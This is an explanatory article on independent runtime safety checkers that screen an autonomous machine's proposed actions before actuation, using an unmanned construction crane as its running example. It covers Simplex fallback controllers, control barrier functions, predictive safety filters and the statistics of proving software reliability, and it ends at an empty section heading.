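# Independent safety checks on autonomous machines before they act, with construction as the example

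## What is a safety check before actuation?

A safety check before actuation is a separate program that examines each action an autonomous machine is about to take and can change or stop it before any part of the machine moves. It sits between the software that chooses actions and the motors, valves and brakes that carry them out. Warehouse robots, drones, road vehicles and cranes can all have one. Engineers' names for it include safety filter, runtime assurance and guardrail. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a research review by the head of a company in the field, calls the step "runtime action authorization".

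### One beam, from sensing to movement

Suppose a crane with no operator in its cab has to lay a steel beam across two columns of a half-built frame. Workers have hooked the beam on, and two others stand near the columns, ready to bolt its ends.

The crane first measures its boom's angle and length, the weight on the hook and the wind, and uses cameras and laser scanners to locate the columns, the beam and the people. Software combines these readings into an estimate of where everything is. The estimate can be wrong because dust hides objects, instruments drift, and every reading is slightly old when it arrives.

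The controller then plans a route for the beam (up, round, then down until the bolt holes line up). The controller is the program that decides what the machine should do next, and it is often learned from data or very complex. It picks the next short piece of the route, for instance a swing to the left at 1.2 metres per second. The swing is still only a proposal, an action the controller has chosen but the machine has not yet performed.

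A separate program, the checker, examines each proposed action before the machine carries it out. It compares the proposal with a set of limits. The load must not exceed what the crane's maker allows at that reach, the beam must stay clear of people and steelwork, and the frame must still stand once the beam rests on it. In Or's notation, the decision is a function G(a, s, C, e), where a is the proposed action, s the estimated state of the world, C the list of limits in force, and e the evidence about whether the estimate is reliable, such as a signal that a sensor is healthy. The controller's confidence is not enough to approve an action, because a learned model can assign a high probability to an unsafe one.

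If the checker allows the command, actuation follows, which is when the command reaches a motor, valve, brake or other part that acts on the physical world. The swing motor turns, the beam moves, and the cycle starts again with new readings. Small motion commands go through this cycle repeatedly, while other commands are issued only once. For example, when the beam sits on its columns, the controller proposes to release it, and once the hook lets go, the frame carries the weight instead of the crane.

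### Four answers and two kinds of error

The checker can allow a proposal, modify it, replace it with a fallback, or refuse it. A short sum shows how the answers come apart. Or gives it for a warehouse robot that drives towards an obstacle and needs this much room to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2b) + m

In this formula, v is the speed, t the delay between sensing and braking, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres of clear space. If something blocks the view and the sensors can reliably show only 0.8 metres to be clear, the robot must not go ahead at that speed.

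Suppose the crane's beam is closing on a column with the same figures. (A real beam hangs from a rope and swings on after the crane brakes, so a real margin would be larger.) With two metres clear, the checker allows the proposal unchanged. With 0.8 metres clear, it can modify the proposal by cutting the speed to 1.0 metre per second, which shortens the stopping distance to 0.76 metres. If the beam is already moving and the clear space has shrunk to less than the margin, slowing down is not enough. The checker then replaces the proposal with the fallback, a simple action the machine takes instead of a forbidden one, such as holding still or lowering the load. A plain refusal sends nothing to the motors, which is enough when the crane is at rest. For example, if the controller proposes to release the hook while one end of the beam is off its seat, the crane keeps holding the beam. Or also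 lists escalation, in which the checker passes the question to a person.

A crane's fallback must be chosen carefully, because a stopped crane may still have a load in the air. Kakizaki (柿崎, 2026), an engineer at the Japanese contractor Takenaka, described several fallbacks in a presentation to Japan's labour ministry on tower cranes. If the link to a remote operator lags by more than a set time, for example 500 milliseconds, the crane holds its position. After a minor fault, such as a brief sensor error, it carries the load to the nearest safe set-down point or a waiting area and keeps it a few centimetres above the ground.

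A checker can make two kinds of error. One is a false pass, in which it allows an unsafe action. For example, a crane's map may show an empty column top when a worker has climbed up there since the last scan. The checker's arithmetic is correct, but the map is out of date, so the checker lets the beam swing towards the worker. A wider term, Or's "silent failure", covers false passes and any other action that the checker allows without enough evidence. By that definition, letting a crane swing a beam past a platform without checking whether anyone is on it is a failure, even if the platform is empty and the beam hits nothing.

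A false refusal occurs when the checker blocks a safe action. Suppose the sensors put the column 1.1 metres away, give or take 0.3. A cautious checker assumes 0.8 metres and refuses a full-speed swing. If the true distance is 1.1 metres, the swing was safe and the site has lost a little time. Reducing false passes tends to increase false refusals. A checker that refused everything would never make a false pass, but the crane would never place the beam. The less precisely the crane can locate the column, the more safe swings the checker must refuse in order to block the unsafe ones.

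### Why construction is a hard case

Builders lift heavy loads close to people. In the United States, construction workers make up 7.5% of the workforce and 20% of workplace deaths, according to Bedrock Robotics (2026), which fits excavators with autonomous controls and so has an interest in the comparison. Kakizaki writes that the greatest risk with automatic cranes is contact with workers while the load is being raised or lowered, and that many of these accidents happen because the load swings. He would restrict automatic lifting to loads of constant shape, weight and rigging, such as precast panels or bundles of reinforcing bar, and would exclude shapeless loads wrapped in tarpaulin.

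The site also changes as work proceeds. Each beam the crane sets down alters the structure that must carry the next one, and a half-built frame may lack the bracing and floors that will steady it later. An approval from ten minutes ago is therefore little evidence that the present step is safe. Unlike an office program, which can restart from its last saved file after a crash, a frame that has fallen on the people beneath it cannot be restored to its earlier state and the step tried again.

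Opinions differ on how much harder this makes autonomy. Caterpillar's chief technology officer, Jaime Mineart, recalled that the industry long thought building sites "too variable, too chaotic, too hard to map and predict", as Waldschmidt (2026) reported in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES (Video)*. Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* argues that a site is much easier than the open road, with its fast traffic and endless odd situations. This argument is good for a roller on flat earth, which can stop almost anywhere without harm, but weaker for a crane holding a beam over a frame.

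### Tests, alarms, approvals and interlocks

Other safeguards resemble the check but do a different job. Testing before release gives evidence about the situations testers encountered, while the check examines the specific action about to happen. A machine can have both. Bedrock Robotics ran its excavators on active sites under human supervision for a year before removing the operators, and the machines now also stop by themselves when a person or unauthorised object comes too close. The company did not state whether a program separate from its learned model triggers the stop, so it is unclear whether the excavators have a checker in the sense used here.

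An alarm relies on someone to react and does not change the command. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) describes a guidance system that warns the operator when a person enters the work zone. Caterpillar will fit collision warning and collision mitigation as standard on most of its new construction machines during 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Cat makes collision warning tech standard* (2026). Collision mitigation, in which the machine acts by itself, is closer to a check before actuation.

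A person who approves each step acts at the same point as the checker, before the machine moves. This may be the best arrangement for the decision to release the hook, since the crane can wait, but it is impractical for a stream of small motion commands. Many sites use a looser arrangement, in which a supervisor watches and can intervene. Kakizaki wants the supervisor to keep a hand on the emergency stop throughout automatic running, because a person may notice something that the sensors miss, such as a gust catching the load. But the supervisor acts after the movement has begun. A beam travelling at 1.2 metres per second covers 1.2 metres during one second of hesitation, which is more than the stopping distance in the example above.

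The safety check developed from the interlock, a mechanical or electrical device that prevents an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven will not run with its door open because the open door breaks a circuit. On many cranes, a switch cuts the hoist motor when the hook rises too near the tip of the boom. Like the checker, an interlock can prevent an action but has no part in choosing it. However, an interlock handles only one simple condition, and a switch cannot calculate whether a frame will stand with one more beam on it.

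Software has that ability but is harder to inspect. Japan's structural rules for cranes are written for physical switches and relays (electrically operated switches), and Kakizaki reports that inspectors want safety devices they can verify by eye, which rules out a program inside an industrial control computer. He regards the rules as decades out of date. Where no certified hardware is on the market, he asks the ministry to accept software control combined with human supervision. His employer would benefit from the change, and the inspectors' concern is reasonable, because anyone can test a switch by pressing it, while a program may have far more possible states than anyone could try. His preconditions keep part of the old protection by requiring a mechanical brake that a spring or gravity closes without a software command and that can hold the heaviest load the crane may lift.

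### Autonomy on building sites in 2026

In January 2026, de Dobbelaere, of the manufacturer Komatsu, wrote in *Optimised sites are critical to construction machine autonomy* that fully autonomous machines were "not yet a reality". That has since changed in earthmoving. On 17 August, Bedrock Robotics announced that its excavators were digging with no operator on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthwork site in Texas. Obando (2026) wrote in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that "the excavator cab is now empty" on a number of sites. A person still supervises the machines and can step in, according to Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*, which covered the company's fundraising in October.

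Other machines do narrower tasks. At a solar plant in Louisiana, 72-tonne machines from Built Robotics lift and drive close to 1,000 steel beams a day, inside marked areas and under human supervision, according to El HuffPost's *Robots de 72 toneladas ya clavan vigas de acero completamente solos*, published in July. About ten of them do more than half of the site's pile driving, according to *Robot Konstruksi Otonom Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026), a report in the Indonesian outlet JawaPos. In Austin, Texas, a driverless roller compacted soil on an airport extension for 30 days, and the contractor told Fast Company that it had no accidents. That period is too short to be strong evidence of safety, because a machine that averaged one accident a month would still have more than a one-in-three chance of having none in 30 days.

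Trade-fair demonstrations are separate from machines already at work. Waldschmidt reported that Caterpillar previewed five autonomous construction lines in Las Vegas in January, while the driverless trucks it already had at work were in mines and at a Virginia quarry. According to Power Progress, a visitor to the ConExpo fair in March directed a 13-ton excavator to dig a trench autonomously, and the supplier, Gravis Robotics, also had autonomous excavation under way at Manchester Airport. LUYTEN announced a tower crane that prints concrete walls. The closest of these projects to the beam job is planned to start in early 2027, when the London start-up All3 intends to use four-legged robots to assemble building components in Koblenz, Germany, as Nebius' *AI is moving onto the construction site* reported.

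Cranes are less automated than diggers, though the idea of automating them is old. *Developments toward an Autonomous Robotic Crane for Automated Steel Construction* (Saidi, Lytle and Scott, 2003) describes work towards a crane that would place steel beams by itself, building on earlier research in which people placed beams by remote control. In January 2026, Kakizaki reported that automatic crane operation in Japan was still mostly at the trial stage. The exceptions were repetitive runs, such as shuttling between fixed points or carrying concrete at dams, and an operator watched even those. Fewer than 1% of tower crane jobs used remote control. People still attached and detached the loads and made the fine movements that bring a beam down onto its bolt holes.

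## Why check with a second program?

Without a checker, engineers would have to do too much testing before everyone trusted the controller, even if they spent the money saved on a better one. An engineer might still reasonably prefer to leave the checker out, because it costs money to build, adds a small delay to every command and will sometimes block safe work.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

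Programs do not wear out as motors do. A flaw is in the code from the start and does harm only when a situation triggers it. Butler and Finelli (1991) reasoned in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that because situations arise more or less at random, the failures do too. If a program has a chance p of failing on any one input, its chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

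Suppose a contractor wants to show that a crane's controller makes an unsafe proposal on fewer than one lift in a million. The testers run n lifts and see no failure. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a controller with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would survive the test only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3.0 million

Showing with 95% confidence that a crane's program fails less than once in a million lifts takes about three million lifts without a failure, and 99% confidence takes 4.6 million. A million lifts without a failure would be weak evidence, like the Austin roller's 30 days without an accident. A crane that placed 100 beams a day would need 82 years to make three million lifts. If it failed in year 40, the engineers would repair the program and have to start the count again.

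Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about aircraft, which have even stricter targets. They calculated that if the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion, a single test rig would run for about 1.14 million years before the first expected failure. With 10,000 rigs running at once, it would take 114 years. They also considered extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six versions. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 42 years even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than real operation.

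A computer can simulate three million lifts in far less than 82 years, but the calculation holds only if the test cases come up as often as they would in real use and something reliable judges each answer right or wrong. A simulated site contains only the hazards that its programmers thought of. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) set these two conditions in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* and judged that testing can feasibly give strong evidence of failure rates down to about one in 10,000. By the formula above, showing a rate that low takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

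Counting commands instead of lifts doesn't help either. A controller that issues ten commands a second reaches three million in under four days, but consecutive commands are issued in almost the same scene, so they are hardly separate trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that treating test results as independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because a program with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. Their method accounts for the assessor's doubt about independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, later derived worst-case figures for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

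If two programs each fail once in 1,000 occasions and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test can establish that independence. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent, underestimating the rate of joint failure about a thousandfold. In experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than independence predicts. A second program of the same kind as the first may well help, but nobody can say by how much. Supporting a number requires a different sort of evidence about the checker.

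### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a faulty program.

Some programs produce a piece of evidence, known as a witness, along with each answer, and a separate checker examines it. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) point out that the checker is usually much simpler than the program that found the answer, and that the user has to trust only the checker. Proving the original programs correct was beyond the automatic tools of the time, but the team proved checkers correct for several algorithms from LEDA, a widely used software library.

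Planning a route is likewise harder than checking one. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (2023), which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing extremely fast with the size of the problem. Practical planners sample many possible movements and test them for collisions, and these tests take most of the computing time. Checking a finished route requires the same tests only along that route. *Learning-Based Proxy Collision Detection for Robot Motion Planning Applications* (2019) reports an experiment in which a robot arm's planner used a fast, learned approximation of where collisions occur. A conventional collision checker then examined each point of the finished route, and the planner repaired any point that failed. With a slow planner, the checking took a negligible share of the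 time.

That experiment measured speed, which is not quite the same as simplicity, but the checker is also simpler because it doesn't have to search for a route or judge whether the route is short or elegant. It still depends on the map. Spotting a worker in a camera image is as hard for the checker as for the controller, so the argument works for geometry and for comparing a load with a limit, but much less well for perception.

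The designer also has some choice over how to divide the work between the controller and the checker. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes this trade-off in programs that solve logical puzzles. Their early proofs were hard to produce but very easy to check, while modern formats are easy to produce and harder to check. A crane's controller could likewise send only a command and leave the checker to work out the clearances, or it could supply the whole route with the nearest obstacle marked at each point. A design called certified control keeps the checker small by requiring the controller to submit such evidence with every proposal.

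A small checker can be formally verified, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that it meets its specification for every possible input. The specification is the written statement of what the program must do or must never allow. Because the proof covers every input, nobody has to run three million trials.

The proof does not cover anything outside the specification, or any flaw in the software underneath. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) described testing a compression program with automatically generated inputs. The program's developers had proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs together. Over 105 million runs, the program's own code made no memory errors, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), but the tests found two bugs. One was in the runtime,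 the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, and a crafted file of 156 bytes could trigger it. The other was in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification. Lean's developers have also had to fix a flaw in the small core program that checks proofs, and a separately written proof checker did not have that flaw.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Even a proved checker leaves some doubt. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use that doubt in a calculation. The idea grew out of Littlewood's work assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station had two systems that could each shut the reactor down. The main one ran on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought so much code could plausibly be faultless. The backup was hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

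For a crane, the calculation needs two probabilities. The first is the controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on one randomly chosen occasion. The second is the probability that the checker is not perfect. "Perfect" here means only that the checker will never, however long it runs, commit the critical failure, which is a false pass. A slow or clumsy checker can still be perfect in this sense.

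On any occasion there are four possibilities.

| Controller's proposal | Checker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Perfect | No unsafe movement |
| Safe | Flawed | No unsafe movement |
| Unsafe | Perfect | Checker stops it |
| Unsafe | Flawed | It may get through |

Only the case in the last row can cause harm. For that case, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a flawed checker misses every unsafe proposal. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most the chance that the controller is wrong on this occasion and the checker is flawed.

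The remaining step is to multiply the probability that the controller fails by the probability that the checker is flawed, which requires the two events to be independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two urns to explain why they are in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. The first urn holds a ball for every occasion the controller could meet, coloured black if the controller fails on it. The second holds a ball for every checker that comparable teams could have written for this job by the same methods, coloured black if the checker is flawed. Building the checker is a single draw from the second urn, and each new occasion is a draw from the first, so the colour of one ball doesn't affect the colour of the other.

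Say the first urn holds 1,000 balls and the second 100, with one black ball in each and every ball equally likely. Of the 100,000 possible pairs, one is black on both sides:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The controller and the second program together fail at most once in 100,000 occasions. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Showing that the controller alone fails at most once in 1,000 occasions takes only about 3,000, and the rest of the claim comes from analysing the second program, which is small.

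The same multiplication would be wrong for two ordinary failure rates, because some occasions are harder than others, and when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. This problem does not arise with perfection, because it is a property of the checker as a whole and does not vary from one occasion to the next.

Either of Sizewell's two systems could shut down the reactor. A crane's checker instead monitors a controller that works all the time. Littlewood and Rushby treat this arrangement separately, using the rate of failure over time instead of the chance of failure on a single occasion. If the controller makes an unsafe proposal once in 1,000 hours and the checker has a 1% chance of being flawed, unsafe proposals get through at most once in 100,000 hours, leaving aside failures caused by anything the two programs share.

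The 1% chance that the checker is flawed is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby thought values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. The claim is also fragile, because a single false pass in the final tests shows that the checker is flawed, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developers replace it entirely. However, the assumption that a flawed checker misses everything is pessimistic, because a real checker with one obscure bug would still stop most unsafe proposals.

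### When the two numbers move together

In practice the assessor (the engineer or regulator who must judge the machine) does not know either number. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole project misunderstood the job. If it did, the controller's pfd is 0.01 and the checker has a 10% chance of being flawed. Otherwise both numbers are practically zero. Her average estimates are then 0.001 and 0.01, as before. But the average of the product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, ten times the earlier answer from multiplying the averages, because both numbers are high in the same case.

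Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link between the two programs' failures can only come from something above both programs, such as a shared sensor or a shared misreading of the requirements. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes both programs wrong at once. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of filtering spikes out of sensor readings. Sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when everything after it is duplicated.

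Their remedy is to set aside a separate probability, C, for common causes, and to assume that both programs fail whenever one occurs:

chance that the pair fails ≤ C + (1 − C) × 0.001 × 0.01

With C at 0.00001, which they consider plausible and cautious, the answer is about 0.00002. The total can't fall below C, however good the two programs are. If both improve until each number is 0.0001, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the total stays just above C. For a crane whose controller and checker read the same laser scanner, adding a second scanner may reduce the risk more than a better proof would.

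In a follow-up paper, *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) asked what an assessor can claim if she doesn't know how her two beliefs are linked. In their example, she is 95% sure that the controller's pfd is below 0.00001 and 95% sure that the checker's chance of being flawed is below 0.01. The worst average pfd consistent with those beliefs is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt, because the system could fail on every demand in those cases. If she is also certain that the two numbers never exceed 0.001 and 0.1, the bound drops to 0.00001 or lower. What she can rule out with certainty therefore matters more than how good her best guess is. To get a confidence level instead of an average, she can multiply the claims and add the doubts, so if she is 95% sure of each claim, she can be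 90% sure of the product.

Testing the checker reduces the doubt only slowly, because a long run without failures fits both a perfect checker and one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand (pfd) so low that the checker would probably never fail in its working life. Their example is a reactor protection system needed about twice a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 occasions, the pfd must be about 0.0001. A crane's checker that met 10,000 unsafe proposals in its life would need a pfd of about one in a million. In one illustrative calculation, 100,000 tests without a failure lowered the upper bound on the chance that the checker isn't quasi-perfect only from 78% to 74%, and it took ten million to make that chance negligible. Confidence in the checker depends mostly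 on the starting belief, which has to come from simplicity and proof.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, showed that these cautious estimates stay cautious as long as tests reveal no failures, but can become optimistic or absurd once they do. If an assessor assumes that a flawed checker misses every unsafe proposal, a single catch would imply that the checker is perfect. A checker on a working crane would make such catches routinely. The assumption is fine for a forecast made before the crane enters service, but it needs revising before the crane's log is used to update that forecast.

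### A perfect check of the wrong thing

A proof ties a program to its specification, and the specification may be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used commands from whichever one it rated healthier. The one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning system was designed to ignore it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both faults to one mistaken idea of what made a computer "healthy". They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, a property taken directly from what keeps the aircraft safe. This would have raised the alarm much earlier.

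A checker can also do harm by acting when it should not. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received accurate readings that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. It was designed to treat such readings as impossible and as a sign that a data link had failed, and this triggered an automatic reset. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so proving that it met the specification would not have prevented the blackout.

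The total risk is therefore the harm from a missed danger times its rate, plus the harm from a needless intervention times its rate. Adding a checker reduces the first part but introduces the second. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that either needless interventions must do little harm, or there must be very strong evidence that the checker won't cause them, perhaps enough to put the chance of such a flaw at one in a million. On a crane, the harm depends on when the checker intervenes. Refusing to release the hook delays work by a few minutes, while stopping abruptly while the crane is turning can set the beam swinging.

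### A proved stop rule on an inspection robot

Littlewood and Rushby say that a claim of possible perfection requires a formal specification that captures the real hazard, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) attempted all three for one safety rule on a small four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. Its controller was ordinary navigation software, which estimates the robot's position from laser scans and can occasionally choose an unsafe movement. The checker's rule was to stop immediately if an obstacle was within 5 centimetres. A third, very short program between the controller and the wheels forwarded the controller's speed commands unless the checker had signalled a stop, in which case it sent a speed of zero.

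The team used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible execution, to prove that whenever the checker's decision program records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. This is weaker than the rule in two ways. The proven property has "eventually" where the rule has "immediately", because the tool cannot express time limits. The program also records that the robot has stopped straight after sending the stop command, so the proof shows that the command is sent but not that the wheels stop. The team also proved that the program in between always outputs zero speed when a stop is requested and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. This second proof used a model of the program, since the version that runs on the robot is in another language.

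The model and the real program differ in at least one way that matters. In the model, a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. The team says the real program starts forwarding commands again once no new stop signals arrive. If so, it would treat a crashed checker or a broken connection the same as a clear path.

The robot toured three inspection points in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which the researchers moved while it was driving. In the simulation, the checker intervened so often that the researchers retuned the navigation software, and the checker still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected something within the limit. The researchers do not report the number of runs, so the tests cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

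They state what they left out. Nothing verifies the processing of the laser scans, the message-passing software or the operating system. The controller and checker share one computer and one laser scanner, although the design calls for separate ones, so a scanner fault could deprive both of the data they need. They do not argue that standing still is safe, and the robot might halt beside the hazard it came to inspect. The proof also does not establish whether 5 centimetres is enough. A machine with the reaction delay and braking of the warehouse robot discussed earlier could stop within that distance only at about 0.16 metres per second or less, even with no safety margin.

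An assessor could reasonably assign a low probability to a flaw in the stop rule itself. For the whole robot, the shared scanner and computer would make up most of the sum, through C.

A second project for nuclear inspection, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), models a safety wrapper that makes more decisions. It sorts radiation readings into green, amber and red, and keeps the robot out of unsafe zones. Above a critical dose, the robot halts until someone recovers it. A missing signal can therefore never restart the robot, but a person may have to retrieve it from the kind of area it was meant to keep people out of.

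## How does the checker decide, and what follows a refusal?

A rule that stops a robot 5 centimetres from an obstacle works only if the robot is slow. On a faster machine the checker must act earlier, because an accident can become unavoidable before the machine has broken any limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. The researchers distinguish the states that are acceptable now from the safe set, a smaller group of states from which the machine can also stay within its limits in the future. Most checkers work by keeping the machine in its safe set, and the main designs differ in how they do it.

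### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a second and much simpler controller stands by while the complex one works. In each cycle the checker takes three steps:

1. It predicts where the proposed action would leave the machine one moment later.
2. It tests whether the simple controller could take over from there and keep the machine within its limits.
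3. If so, it passes the proposal. If not, it sends the simple controller's command instead.

A machine that starts in the safe set stays in it, because every approved proposal leads to another state in the set, and the simple controller can always keep the machine there. This argument requires the prediction in step 1 to be right, but it doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller's makers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

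Ignoring reaction time and margins, the safe set for a load moving toward a column contains every combination of speed v and clear distance d for which v² ≤ 2bd, where b is the braking deceleration. For most machines, nobody can write the safe set as a short formula like this. The checker can instead simulate the simple controller from the predicted state, and pass the proposal only if the simulation stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest.

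US Air Force F-16s have a system of this kind, with the pilot as the "complex controller". In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. The airliner has a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

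Switching between two controllers is abrupt. A crane that brakes fully, returns to its main controller and brakes fully again a moment later will wear out its brakes and set its load swinging. Designers can prevent this by latching the fallback, which keeps the simple controller in charge until, for example, the load hangs still or a person has looked at the problem.

A simple controller that can do the job must also exist. One exists for keeping an aircraft stable. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Synergistic Redundancy* that nobody had built one for driving a car through traffic without more or less reproducing the complex software. Their own safety layer only has to reach a safe state. A crane is somewhere in between, since a simple program can slow a load and lower it but probably cannot guide a beam between columns.

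### Choosing the nearest permitted action

A filter can choose from the whole range between the proposal and full braking. In each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (a − p)² over every command a that the machine can carry out, subject to a safety condition

Here p is the proposal. If p meets the condition, the smallest possible difference is zero, so p passes unchanged. Otherwise the machine receives the permitted command closest to p.

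The safety condition comes from a function h, known as a control barrier function, that measures how much room the machine has to spare. For the load and the column, h can be the clear distance minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). The less room there is, the more slowly the load may use it up. In the simplest version h may shrink by at most h per second, so it can approach zero but never pass it. Some algebra turns this into a limit on acceleration, in which negative numbers mean braking:

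a ≤ b × (h/v − 1)

Take the earlier speed of 1.2 metres per second and braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, ignore the delay and the margin, and put the column 1.05 metres away. The braking distance is 0.45 metres, so h is 0.6 and

a ≤ 1.6 × (0.6/1.2 − 1) = −0.8

If the controller proposes to continue at a steady speed (p = 0), the filter brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, half the maximum. The filter would have allowed the steady speed with 1.65 metres clear, but only full braking with 0.45 metres clear. A Simplex checker would have let the load travel at full speed almost to the 0.45-metre mark and then braked as hard as it could.

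The hard part is finding h. It has to leave at least one permitted command in every safe state, or the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for that case. It also has to describe the real machine. The figures above assume the load is rigidly fixed to the crane, but if a crane moving at 1.2 metres per second stopped dead, a beam on a 20-metre rope would swing on for about 1.7 metres. A filter built on the rigid model would brake smoothly and report that it had met its condition, but the beam would still hit the column.

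### Keeping a way out

A predictive filter allows an action only if a safe way out still exists afterwards. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the original version. In each cycle, the filter searches for a sequence of future commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a small region known to be safe. The first command must be as close as possible to the proposed one. The machine carries out only that first command, and then the filter searches again. If a search fails, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still ends in the safe region.

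Suppose a crane is about to carry a beam into a narrow gap between two rows of columns. The next ten seconds of movement may be free of collisions, and a checker that looked no further would approve them. The predictive filter also requires a complete plan for getting the beam out of the gap and over a clear place to set it down. If the only set-down area has filled with pallets, the filter keeps the beam out of the gap.

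The region at the end of the plan can be small and simple, because planning ahead extends the area in which the machine may operate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with methods that compute the whole safe set beforehand, so that during operation the filter mostly just looks up a stored function. It also describes a similar filter that needs less computation than the predictive one. This filter simulates a single fixed backup manoeuvre after the proposed step. If the simulated manoeuvre fails to keep the machine safe, the filter uses the backup manoeuvre instead of the proposed step.

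Long plans depend on long forecasts, in which small errors grow. A gust can also push the load to a position from which no valid plan exists. The last valid plan may not help then, because it starts from where the load should have been. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the filter with a way to bring the machine back within its safety limits after such a disturbance, but the machine is outside those limits during the recovery.

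None of these methods checks for a danger that is missing from its list of limits. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this with simulated cars in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They injected faults that made a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget, without necessarily hitting anything. A Simplex checker that monitored only driving safety detected none of the faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no checker. A predictive checker that also tested whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73%. The researchers chose faults that a collision check would miss, so the Simplex result was expected, and the 73% comes from 108 simulated runs. The equivalent on a building site is a beam that is moved without hitting anything but placed on a frame that cannot carry it.

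### Evidence supplied by the controller

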